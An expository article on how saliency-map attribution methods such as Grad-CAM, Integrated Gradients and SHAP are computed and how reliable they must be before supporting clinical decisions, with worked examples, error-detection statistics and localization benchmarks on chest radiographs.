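# How reliable saliency explanations must be before they support medical and other high-stakes decisions

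## Saliency maps and the terms used to judge them

A saliency map is an image that scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to a model's prediction. Viewing software usually lays it over the original picture as a heatmap. On a chest radiograph that a neural network has classified as pneumonia, for example, red might cover a patch of one lung and blue the rest of the film. The procedure that computes the scores is called an attribution method. There are many, and two of them can give quite different maps for the same network and film. Attribution methods can also score moments in an electrocardiogram or the income and debts in a loan application.

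Medicine adopted these maps because a classifier alone gives a number without reasons. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, compare this to a pathology report that gives only a verdict of malignancy and a confidence of 94%. Attribution methods work on networks that are already trained, so a vendor can add a map without rebuilding the product. The maps also suit radiologists, who already reason about where on a film a finding lies. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and expected them to help specialists decide borderline grades and build trust in the network. A systematic review that Aktas and colleagues cite found that 179 of 490 radiology studies of deep-learning diagnosis from January 2016 to January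 2021 included some form of explanation, but only one of them formally measured how good the explanations were. Several widely used methods have failed tests of whether their maps depend on what the network learned, and experts dispute whether medicine needs such explanations at all.

### From pixels to a probability

A computer stores a radiograph as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The classic design for classifying such a grid is the convolutional network, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 96 filters across the picture, each a grid of weights 7 pixels square. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large where the picture resembles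 the filter's pattern. The results for one filter form a feature map. The network then sets negative values to zero (called ReLU, for rectified linear unit) and keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the map. Later layers repeat these steps on the previous layer's feature maps, and their filters respond first to corners, then to textures, then to whole objects. The last layers compute one score for each class from the 9,216 numbers that remain.

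A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

With a score of 2 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "normal", the probability of pneumonia is 0.88. If the score for "normal" drops to −1, the probability rises to 0.95, even though the score for "pneumonia" is unchanged. Many attribution methods therefore explain the score rather than the probability.

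Training sets the weights by comparing the output with the correct label, calculating how the error would change with each weight, and adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation, an efficient way of computing derivatives, does the calculation in the second step. Gradient-based attribution methods also use backpropagation, but they hold the weights fixed and take the derivative with respect to the pixels.

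### How the main methods compute a map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, in which the weight on each pixel directly gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. The map is their size:

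$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

High values in a gradient map mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, but gradient maps tend to be noisy and can miss important evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and the map attributes none of the output to the only input. A gradient map could miss a shadow on a lung in the same way, if the shadow were already so dense that slightly more density would not change the score.

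Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, often an all-black picture:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Each pixel's score is its change from the baseline multiplied by the average gradient along the straight path from the baseline image to the input image. Software approximates this average with 20 to 300 steps. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. The input changes by 2, so its score is 1, which equals the whole output. In general, the pixel scores add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. The method's weakness is that a pixel equal to its baseline value scores zero,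 however the network uses it. With a black baseline, this is a problem on chest films, where air is dark and black pixels can be the finding.

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and not on pixels. It first averages the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each feature map, which gives that map a weight for class $c$, and then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

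$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The bright regions contain patterns that raise the score of the class. The final step removes evidence against the class. The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it is a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide. Display software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and smooths it, which makes the heatmap look finer than it is.

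Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the output at each position. For a patch $p$,

$$R_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

which is simply the score lost when the patch is hidden. This is the most direct of the four, and the slowest. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that methods of this type can need hours for one image, and that the map changes with the size of the square.

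*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes many variants in a single notation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, which produces sharp images, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those images by the Grad-CAM map. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution.

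Shapley-based methods borrow a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the features. They join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the expected prediction when it joins. That change depends on which features have already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls its version SHAP and proves that, among methods that write the prediction as a sum of feature effects, only this division meets three reasonable conditions. One is that a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. An image has too many possible orders to compute them all, so practical versions estimate the average from samples or treat patches as the players. LIME, a related method, hides random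 sets of patches and fits a small linear model to the outputs.

Even methods with good mathematical justification can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, whose baselines are both 0 and whose actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley calculation changes the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time. It gives each input half the credit, because the output rises only when the second change is made, whichever input that is. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

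Many newer image models are transformers, which cut the picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer the tokens mix, and attention weights set how much each token takes from each of the others. By the later layers a token blends many patches, so a weight no longer corresponds to one place in the picture, and displaying the weights directly as a map can mislead. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which traces the mixing back to the input by combining the weights of all layers and allowing for the part of each token that passes through a layer unmixed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout gives the same map whichever class one asks about. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer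 and colleagues, 2020) adds gradients and relevance scores to produce a separate map for each class. Rollout also tracks only what passes through attention, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that this is not the exact course of the network's internal values.

### Two features, opposite rankings

Part of the disagreement between methods is about the question and would remain if every computation were perfect. Ancona and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

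$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Suppose the person has put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second, so that $C$ is \$115,000. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so the second ranks far ahead. Gradient times input, a common method that multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, gives \$105,000 and \$10,000, so the first ranks ahead. (The paper prints the last figure as \$1,000, which does not fit its total.) Both rankings are right, because someone with a spare dollar should put it into the second investment, while most of the predicted capital comes from the first.

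The choice of baseline can reverse the order again. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient times input. If the baseline is instead an investor who holds \$99,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the scores become \$1,050 and \$10,000.

| Method | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 |
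| Gradient times input | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (99,000; 0) | 1,050 | 10,000 |

On a radiograph, a gradient map shows where a slight change to the pixels would alter the score, while the other two show how much the current pixel values contribute to the score compared with a reference image. A clinician looking at a red patch will probably assume the second meaning, and she cannot tell from the colours which method the software used.

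### What it means for a map to be good

Four terms recur in the evaluation of saliency maps. Faithfulness is the degree to which the parts of the input scored as important are the parts that change the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it more broadly as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is the degree to which a map looks right to a domain expert, whatever the model used. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. Localization is the spatial agreement between the map and a region that experts have marked as abnormal. A map is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same.

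An imagined chest X-ray shows how much these can differ. The patient has a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which an expert has outlined as a thin rim at the top of the right lung. A chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, enters lower down, and the word PORTABLE appears in a corner. A network gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.95. Covering the drain lowers the probability to 0.10, but covering the rim of air does not change it. Brightening the X-ray by an amount no reader would notice leaves the output at 0.95, but the output then depends on the word in the corner.

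A saliency map can be faithful, plausible, well localized or stable without having the other three properties. A map that marks the drain on the first film and the corner on the second is faithful both times, but it misses the outlined rim, looks wrong to any radiologist, and is not stable. A soft glow over the upper right lung is plausible at a glance, but it lies mostly below the thin rim, in an area that has no effect on the output, and it jumps to the left lung when the film is brightened. A few stray pixels can score a hit for localization under the "pointing game", a common measure that checks only whether the brightest point falls inside the outline. A radiologist would take those pixels for noise, and they scatter elsewhere on the brighter film. A map that puts the same red square over the stomach on every film is perfectly stable but is not faithful, plausible or well localized.

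The erratic network also shows that stability is not always desirable. A map that stayed on the drain after the brightening would be stable but false. The usual case for stability assumes that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs reaches them by similar reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption explicitly, and it fails for this network.

The drain is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Patients with a drain have usually had a pneumothorax, so a network can score well on old films by detecting drains but then miss untreated patients, who have no drain yet and most need the diagnosis. Aktas and colleagues list drains among the known shortcuts of chest-film models, along with signs of portable imaging and traits of a particular hospital's equipment. A faithful map exposes the shortcut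 by highlighting the drain, which looks like the wrong place to a clinician. But a map may also look wrong because a bad attribution method was applied to a sound network, and the clinician can't tell which from the map alone. A buyer who picks the method with the most sensible-looking maps could easily reject the one that would have revealed the fault, and Ancona and colleagues warn of this bias in judging by eye.

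The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose a method consistently highlights the rim of air while the network's output depends on the drain. The map is plausible, well localized and stable, but it doesn't show what the network relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who assumes the explanation of a reoffending score shows the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that human judgement cannot test for faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

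It is also not enough that users make better decisions with the maps. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Readers would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. They would still learn nothing about what the model had used, though that might be acceptable for some purposes.

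Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the network loses information, so it will fail to match the network's behavior on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful method will probably never be found. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

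## What each clinical use of a saliency map requires

How faithful a saliency map must be depends on its use. Clinicians and developers use maps for at least five purposes, and each relies on a different claim.

| Use | What the user takes the map to show | Property needed | For every patient, or on average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing a reader to a lesion | There may be an abnormality here | Localization | On average, for each type of finding |
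| Deciding whether to accept one prediction | The model used sound evidence here, so it is probably right | Faithfulness, and maps that look different when the model is wrong | Every patient |
| Auditing a model for shortcuts before deployment | The model relies on this feature | Faithfulness | On average, in every group where a shortcut could occur |
| Discovering new signs of disease | This region contains unknown information about the disease | Faithfulness, in a model free of shortcuts | On average, with confirmation in new patients |
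| Justifying a decision | This is the reason for the decision | Faithfulness, and a causal reason if the decision is about treatment | Every patient if a patient asks, on average if a regulator does |

Pointing a reader to a lesion requires the least of a saliency map. She can inspect the marked spot herself, and it doesn't matter whether the network used it. She needs to know how often the marks fall on lesions and how many lesions go unmarked, for each type of finding rather than as an overall average. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria computed Grad-CAM maps for a convolutional network trained on chest films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The brightest point fell inside the expert's box for 96% of enlarged hearts at the NIH, but for only 5% of cases of pleural thickening at two hospitals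 in Hanoi. A mark also doesn't tell the reader what the abnormality is. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (2022), Jin, Li and colleagues showed heatmaps of brain scans to 30 neurosurgeons. The surgeons understood that the colours marked important regions, but found the regions perplexing even when these matched what they already knew.

A clinician deciding whether to accept one prediction relies on a single map, so a method that is reliable on average can still mislead her. If the map highlights the right region, she infers that the prediction is probably correct. This inference requires that the map be faithful and that wrong predictions tend to produce maps that look wrong. Jin and colleagues call the second property informative plausibility and treat faithfulness as its precondition, because an unfaithful method can produce an odd map for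 a correct prediction or a convincing one for an error.

An auditor is in an easier position because she can look at hundreds of maps and test a suspicion directly, for instance by covering the chest drain and running the network again. A few bad maps do little harm, but a method that never displays a certain kind of shortcut is dangerous, because looking at more films will not reveal it. Averaging over all films can also hide a shortcut that occurs in only a few of them. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, recommend comparing the main features behind correct and incorrect predictions, separately for positives and negatives, though they warn that these features may overlap. The maps need not look plausible, since the auditor is looking for implausible ones.

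The same is true of discovery. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of consensus recommendations for AI in medical imaging, proposed using explanation methods to identify imaging biomarkers, features that help to diagnose a disease or predict its course. An undiscovered sign will look wrong to an expert, so a plausibility test would reject it. But a shortcut looks wrong too, and a faithful map displays both in the same way. Telling them apart requires testing on new patients, preferably from other hospitals, and a biological explanation of the sign. Developers and clinicians may also interpret the same odd map differently. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites a study of 112 developers and clinicians in which the developers concentrated on finding new patterns while the clinicians relied on established knowledge.

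A saliency map can show at most which pixels the model's score depended on, and justifying a decision requires more than that. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, argue that physicians need causal detail to justify an intervention, and that patients need an account in everyday language that relates their symptoms to causes. Mattioli and Pelillo accept that feature scores may be enough to communicate a risk, but they ask for a mechanism or an account of what would have changed the outcome when a treatment has to be justified. Brankovic and colleagues give the example of a long hospital stay, which predicts that a patient will deteriorate but gives the doctor nothing to act on.

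The philosopher Alex London, whose position Mattioli and Pelillo review, objects that medicine often succeeds with tested associations and no causal explanation, so accuracy should come first. On his view, a regulator should ask for evidence that the model performs well and doesn't need the maps. His critics reply that trust also requires justification and accountability. Neither argument supports using a saliency map to justify a treatment, because the map neither proves that the model is accurate nor identifies a cause.

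### The map as a test for model error

Chapagai and colleagues describe the usual argument for showing clinicians a heatmap, which is that clinicians will spot the cases where the model relied on the wrong region. Used this way, the map is a diagnostic test for model errors, and its value can be calculated like that of any other diagnostic test.

In an invented example, a model reads 1,000 films and is wrong on 100 of them. The map looks odd in 60 of those and in 180 of the 900 correct cases.

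| | Model wrong | Model right | Total | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map looks odd | 60 | 180 | 240 | 25% |
| Map looks normal | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5.3% |
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Without the map, a clinician would put the chance of error at 10%. An odd-looking map raises it to 25%, and a normal-looking one lowers it to 5.3%. The map is useful, but three quarters of the odd-looking maps are false alarms, and 40 of the 100 errors come with a normal-looking map.

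In general, let $p$ be the model's error rate, $s$ the share of wrong predictions with an odd map and $f$ the share of correct predictions with an odd map. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{odd}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If $s$ and $f$ are equal, they cancel and the result is $p$. Suppose the map had looked odd in 20% of both groups, which is 20 wrong cases and 180 correct ones. The chance of error would be 10% after either an odd map (20 in 200) or a normal one (80 in 800). A map that looks normal equally often in both groups doesn't help detect errors, even if it lies exactly on the lesion every time the model is right.

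In several older studies, saliency maps looked much the same whether the model was right or wrong. *ReLaX* (2021) reviews work on retinal scans that found this. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) describes three studies in which maps apparently failed to help people with wrong predictions because of this similarity.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on two tasks, grading brain tumours and finding tears in the knee's meniscus. They scored each map by the share of its attribution that fell inside the relevant anatomy, giving more weight to the types of scan that mattered most to the model. On brain scans, occlusion best separated right predictions from wrong ones, with median scores of 0.55 and 0.24, but the two ranges largely overlapped, so a middling score could come from either a right or a wrong prediction. Grad-CAM scored 0.04 for both. On knee scans,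 no method scored significantly higher for right predictions than for wrong ones.

The test also requires readers to agree on what looks odd. The neurosurgeons' ratings of heatmap quality had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.528, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the customary minimum. Fleiss' kappa, a second measure of agreement, was 0.009, which is close to chance. With this much disagreement, the same map would alarm one surgeon and reassure another.

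The map must also add information beyond the model's own confidence, which can be displayed with no extra work. On the brain scans, maps with more heat in the right place tended to accompany higher predicted probabilities, so the probability shown beside the map already gave the surgeon part of the same information.

#### A large test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues ran the most direct test of this requirement so far. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the NIH films, then checked 303,768 decisions by each model at the NIH, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the models' reported findings were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect. They scored each map by its enrichment, the share of the heat that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A map with its heat spread evenly scores 1.

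To measure how well a score detects errors, they used the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss gives 0.5, and the invented map above would reach 0.70. These are the results for findings reported by the convolutional network:

| Site | Enrichment of the map | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training site) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
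| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

For the transformer, enrichment stayed between 0.522 and 0.536. Confidence was a modest detector, but it outperformed the convolutional network's maps at all three sites.

The researchers then built an error detector from the model's confidence and the agreement between its outputs for a film and its mirror image. They calibrated it at the NIH, with and without enrichment. For the convolutional network, adding the map changed the detector's score by +0.002 at the NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

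The loss in Hanoi came from a reversal in how map concentration related to error. Among NIH predictions with similar confidence, those with maps concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, predictions with concentrated maps were right more often. The same reversal occurred with LIME and SHAP maps. Chapagai and colleagues think much of it reflects the mix of findings at each hospital, since enrichment was close to chance within individual findings at both sites. A hospital's software would have the same problem, because it would apply one rule to every finding without knowing the local mix in advance.

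A sensible-looking map is little help in detecting errors because a confident false alarm, like a true positive, comes from strong evidence for the finding within the chest. In this convolutional network, the map's values also add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant, before Grad-CAM discards the negative ones. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed over the film and is not an independent check on the decision.

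However, enrichment is a crude measure, because it counts a map on the wrong lung as fully plausible, an error that a radiologist would notice. The study had no human readers, so it rules out this automatic check but does not show what an expert could detect. Using a finer measure, Jin and colleagues found an overlap that makes a large benefit less likely. In the enrichment study, the maps did help to identify findings that the models had missed when the team recalibrated the detector with labelled films from each new site. The gains were 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and external site. The team still thinks that a hospital with labelled films would do better to use them to adjust the model's thresholds and confidence scores. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* also recommends estimates of the model's uncertainty, rather than heatmaps, for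 judging whether a prediction is reliable.

### What a guarantee has to name

A claim that a product's saliency maps are "reliable" is too vague to check. A usable guarantee specifies the population, the failure, the tolerated failure rate and the confidence level. For example, it could specify, with 95% confidence, that on adult chest films taken at a given hospital, the map's brightest point misses a pneumothorax in fewer than 1% of the cases where one is present.

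The population matters because results from one hospital may not hold at another. In the three-site study, the relation between the maps and correctness differed between the NIH and Hanoi, and the models' settings also transferred poorly. With the threshold chosen at the NIH, the convolutional network detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH and under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford films fairly well.

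The failure needs a definition that two people would apply the same way and that states which cases the failure rate is a percentage of. In the invented example, 40 wrong predictions had a normal-looking map. That is 4% of all cases, 5.3% of cases with a normal-looking map, or 40% of the model's errors. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure, but a clinician who has just seen a normal-looking map needs the second, and a safety officer who wants to know what share of errors the maps would miss needs the third.

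The rate and the confidence together determine how many cases a study must include. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent cases is then $0.99^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, that chance must be no more than 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So for a tolerated failure rate of 1%, a study needs 299 cases without a failure, or 473 if the plan allows for one. Dividing 3 by the tolerated rate approximates the number of cases needed with no failures, giving 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

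These numbers are minimums. Several films of the same patient are not independent, and the NIH test set had 21,834 films from only 6,161 patients. If the failure is counted among the model's errors, all 300 cases must be errors, which takes about 3,000 films when the model is wrong 10% of the time. Rare findings are even harder to test. The Stanford set contained 16 films with a pneumothorax, and no failures among them would still be compatible with a failure rate of 17%.

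Testing a sample of patients cannot show that a property of a saliency map holds for every patient. When a hospital uses a map to accept a single prediction or to explain a decision to the person it concerns, testing can at most show a low failure rate among similar patients. The hospital then has to decide whether that rate is low enough, given the harm a misleading map could do.

### Published criteria

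Researchers have proposed several sets of criteria for clinical explanations, but the main ones set no minimum for faithfulness. Jin and colleagues have five criteria:

- Clinicians can understand the explanation without technical knowledge.
- It is relevant to their reasoning.
- It is truthful, their word for faithful.
- Its plausibility is informative.
- It arrives within a tolerable waiting time.

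They judged that all 16 heatmap methods failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility, but they note that no benchmark exists and that how truthful a map must be may depend on the task. The 0.667 minimum in their study applies to agreement between raters, not to whether a map is faithful.

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, propose a framework for evaluating explanations. It tests consistency under small changes to the image, then plausibility, then fidelity (another word for faithfulness), and finally usefulness to clinicians, and reports the results on a scorecard. The paper states that the framework sets no acceptance thresholds and that developers must define and justify their own for each application.

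The order of these tests matters. Lago and colleagues at the FDA test plausibility before fidelity and want a method to pass both before clinicians evaluate it, to save the clinicians' time. Jin and colleagues require truthfulness first. Lago's order is reasonable for a tool that points to lesions, but in an audit it could eliminate the method that exposes a shortcut. Lago and colleagues do advise measuring the two properties independently, but they still treat low plausibility as a reason to stop.

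CLIX-M, the checklist by Brankovic and colleagues, avoids this problem by asking for the purpose of the explanation first. Its other 13 items include agreement with clinicians' reasoning, correctness, consistency, bias and limitations. Some checks apply to a whole cohort, such as how often maps highlight regions known to be relevant, and others to individual patients, such as whether an explanation supports a safe action. Clinicians rate relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales, and the rating required depends on the use. If the only aim is to find faults in the model, the clinical items may not matter. Brankovic and colleagues wrote the checklist because widely used reporting guidelines for medical AI, including TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM, do not fully cover how to evaluate explanations. They call it provisional, and the 2026 paper *A generative AI multi-agent framework with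 integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that CLIX-M still needs prospective validation and that no validated instrument covers both technical fidelity and clinical relevance.

*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a recent review, suggests that an explanation in emergency triage should appear in less than two seconds, and attributes the figure to FDA guidance from 2023. On the brain scans in Jin and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM took 0.7 seconds, which is within that limit, while occlusion took nearly half an hour. But occlusion's maps differed most between right and wrong predictions, so a speed limit alone would have ruled out the more informative method.

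Many studies measure none of these properties. Of the 62 studies covered by the 2025 meta-analysis *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 16 measured fidelity, 10 measured consistency and 6 measured localization. Researchers who do use a checklist decide for themselves what counts as passing, because the checklist sets no thresholds. In *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a 2026 study of blood-sugar prediction in diabetes, clinicians compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols, and the researchers looked for support in the literature. They declared the CLIX-M requirement for plausibility satisfied, although CLIX-M doesn't specify what level would satisfy it. They also concluded that the patterns reflected mechanisms rather than coincidence, but agreement with clinicians' expectations cannot establish that.

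## Comparing saliency maps with experts' markings

Localization is the easiest property of a saliency map to score. A radiologist outlines the abnormality on each film, software computes the map, and a formula compares the two. But the common formulas give high scores for different things, and a score means little unless it is compared with the score of a map that contains no information about the patient.

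### The measures on one film

Suppose the imagined film of a pneumothorax has 10,000 pixels, and the expert's outline of the rim of air covers 200 of them, or 2%. Some measures need a yes or no for every pixel, so the software keeps the pixels above a chosen saliency value and drops the rest. An invented map might give these results at three such thresholds:

| Pixels kept | Inside the outline | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
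|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Brightest 600 | 150 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Precision is the share of the kept pixels that lie inside the outline. Recall is the share of the outline that they cover. Intersection over union divides the area that the kept pixels and the outline have in common by the total area that they cover together. In the second row that is

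$$\frac{150}{600 + 200 - 150} = 0.23$$

and a perfect match would score 1. The first two rows score almost the same, although the first leaves out 70% of the rim and the second marks 450 pixels outside it.

The area under the precision-recall curve avoids the choice of a threshold. The software lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and measures the area beneath the line. A simple estimate multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that step:

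$$0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.45 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.02 \approx 0.30$$

If a lesion fills about 2% of the film, random noise would have a precision of about 2% at every threshold, so the area under its precision-recall curve would be about 0.02. If the lesion filled a fifth of the film, noise would score 0.20. Scores from datasets with lesions of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

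The hit rate in the pointing game is the share of films on which the map's brightest pixel falls inside the outline. A pixel chosen at random would fall inside the outline of this rim 2% of the time. On a film with two lesions, the map scores a full hit if its brightest pixel falls on either one, even if it doesn't highlight the other.

The share of saliency inside the outline needs no threshold either, but how much it means depends on the size of the outlined area. If 18% of the invented map's saliency lies within the rim, where an evenly spread map would put only 2%, the map concentrates on the rim nine times as strongly as an uninformative one. An enlarged heart might fill 30% of a film, and a share of 40% would then be only 1.3 times the even spread. Chapagai and colleagues used the same ratio, with the whole chest as the region, to calculate enrichment.

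A map spread evenly over the image is still a lenient baseline, because disease does not occur in random places. The heart is near the middle of the film, so drawing the same blob there for every patient would score well at locating an enlarged heart, without any model.

### Eight methods and four criteria

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used a baseline of this stricter kind. They trained convolutional networks on two public collections of chest X-rays, 10,675 for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. The training labels recorded only whether each X-ray showed the disease. Experts had also outlined each pneumothorax and drawn boxes around each pneumonia. The team averaged all the markings from the training and validation X-rays into a single picture, which served as the "map" for every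 test patient. For an upper baseline, they trained a U-Net, which draws outlines, and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes, directly on the markings.

These are the mean areas under the precision-recall curve:

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
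| Network trained on the markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI divides the image into small regions, scores them with Integrated Gradients, and merges the highest-scoring ones. It was the only method that did significantly better than the average picture. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average picture, and the other four methods did worse. For pneumonia, the average picture outscored all seven of these methods. XRAI's scores varied greatly from film to film, with a standard deviation for pneumothorax of 0.240, larger than the mean, so the mean is a poor guide to how well XRAI will do on any one film.

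How well a map appears to perform depends on the measure. The more familiar area under the receiver operating characteristic curve gives credit for every background pixel that a map leaves dark, and most of a film is background. Smoothed Integrated Gradients scored 0.640 for pneumothorax on that measure, where chance is 0.5, but 0.024 on the precision-recall measure.

Localization was one of four criteria. The second was a randomization test, which checks that a map changes when random weights replace the learned ones. To pass, the map from the randomized network had to resemble the original less than the maps of two different films resemble each other on average. For the third, self-consistency, which they call repeatability, Arun and colleagues compared maps from two networks of the same design trained from different random starts. For the fourth, reproducibility, they compared maps from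 two different designs. They measured resemblance with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with nothing in common, and used 0.5 as the lower pass mark for the last two criteria.

The next table lists the datasets on which each method passed, using the lower baselines.

| Method | Better than the average marking | Randomization test | Self-consistency | Reproducibility |
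|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided Backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
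| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

No method passed every test on either dataset. XRAI, the best at localization, failed the randomization test on both. After the team randomized every layer of the pneumothorax network, XRAI's maps still had a similarity of 0.814 to the originals, while its maps of different films had a similarity of 0.631 to each other. The methods that passed the randomization test on both datasets were no better at localization than a single fixed map used for every patient.

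Some of these passes and failures were narrow. On the pneumothorax films, Grad-CAM passed the randomization test with a similarity of 0.430, just under the limit of 0.435, and the plain gradient failed with 0.250, just over its limit of 0.239. Both margins are well within the reported spread of the scores. XRAI failed much more clearly on these films.

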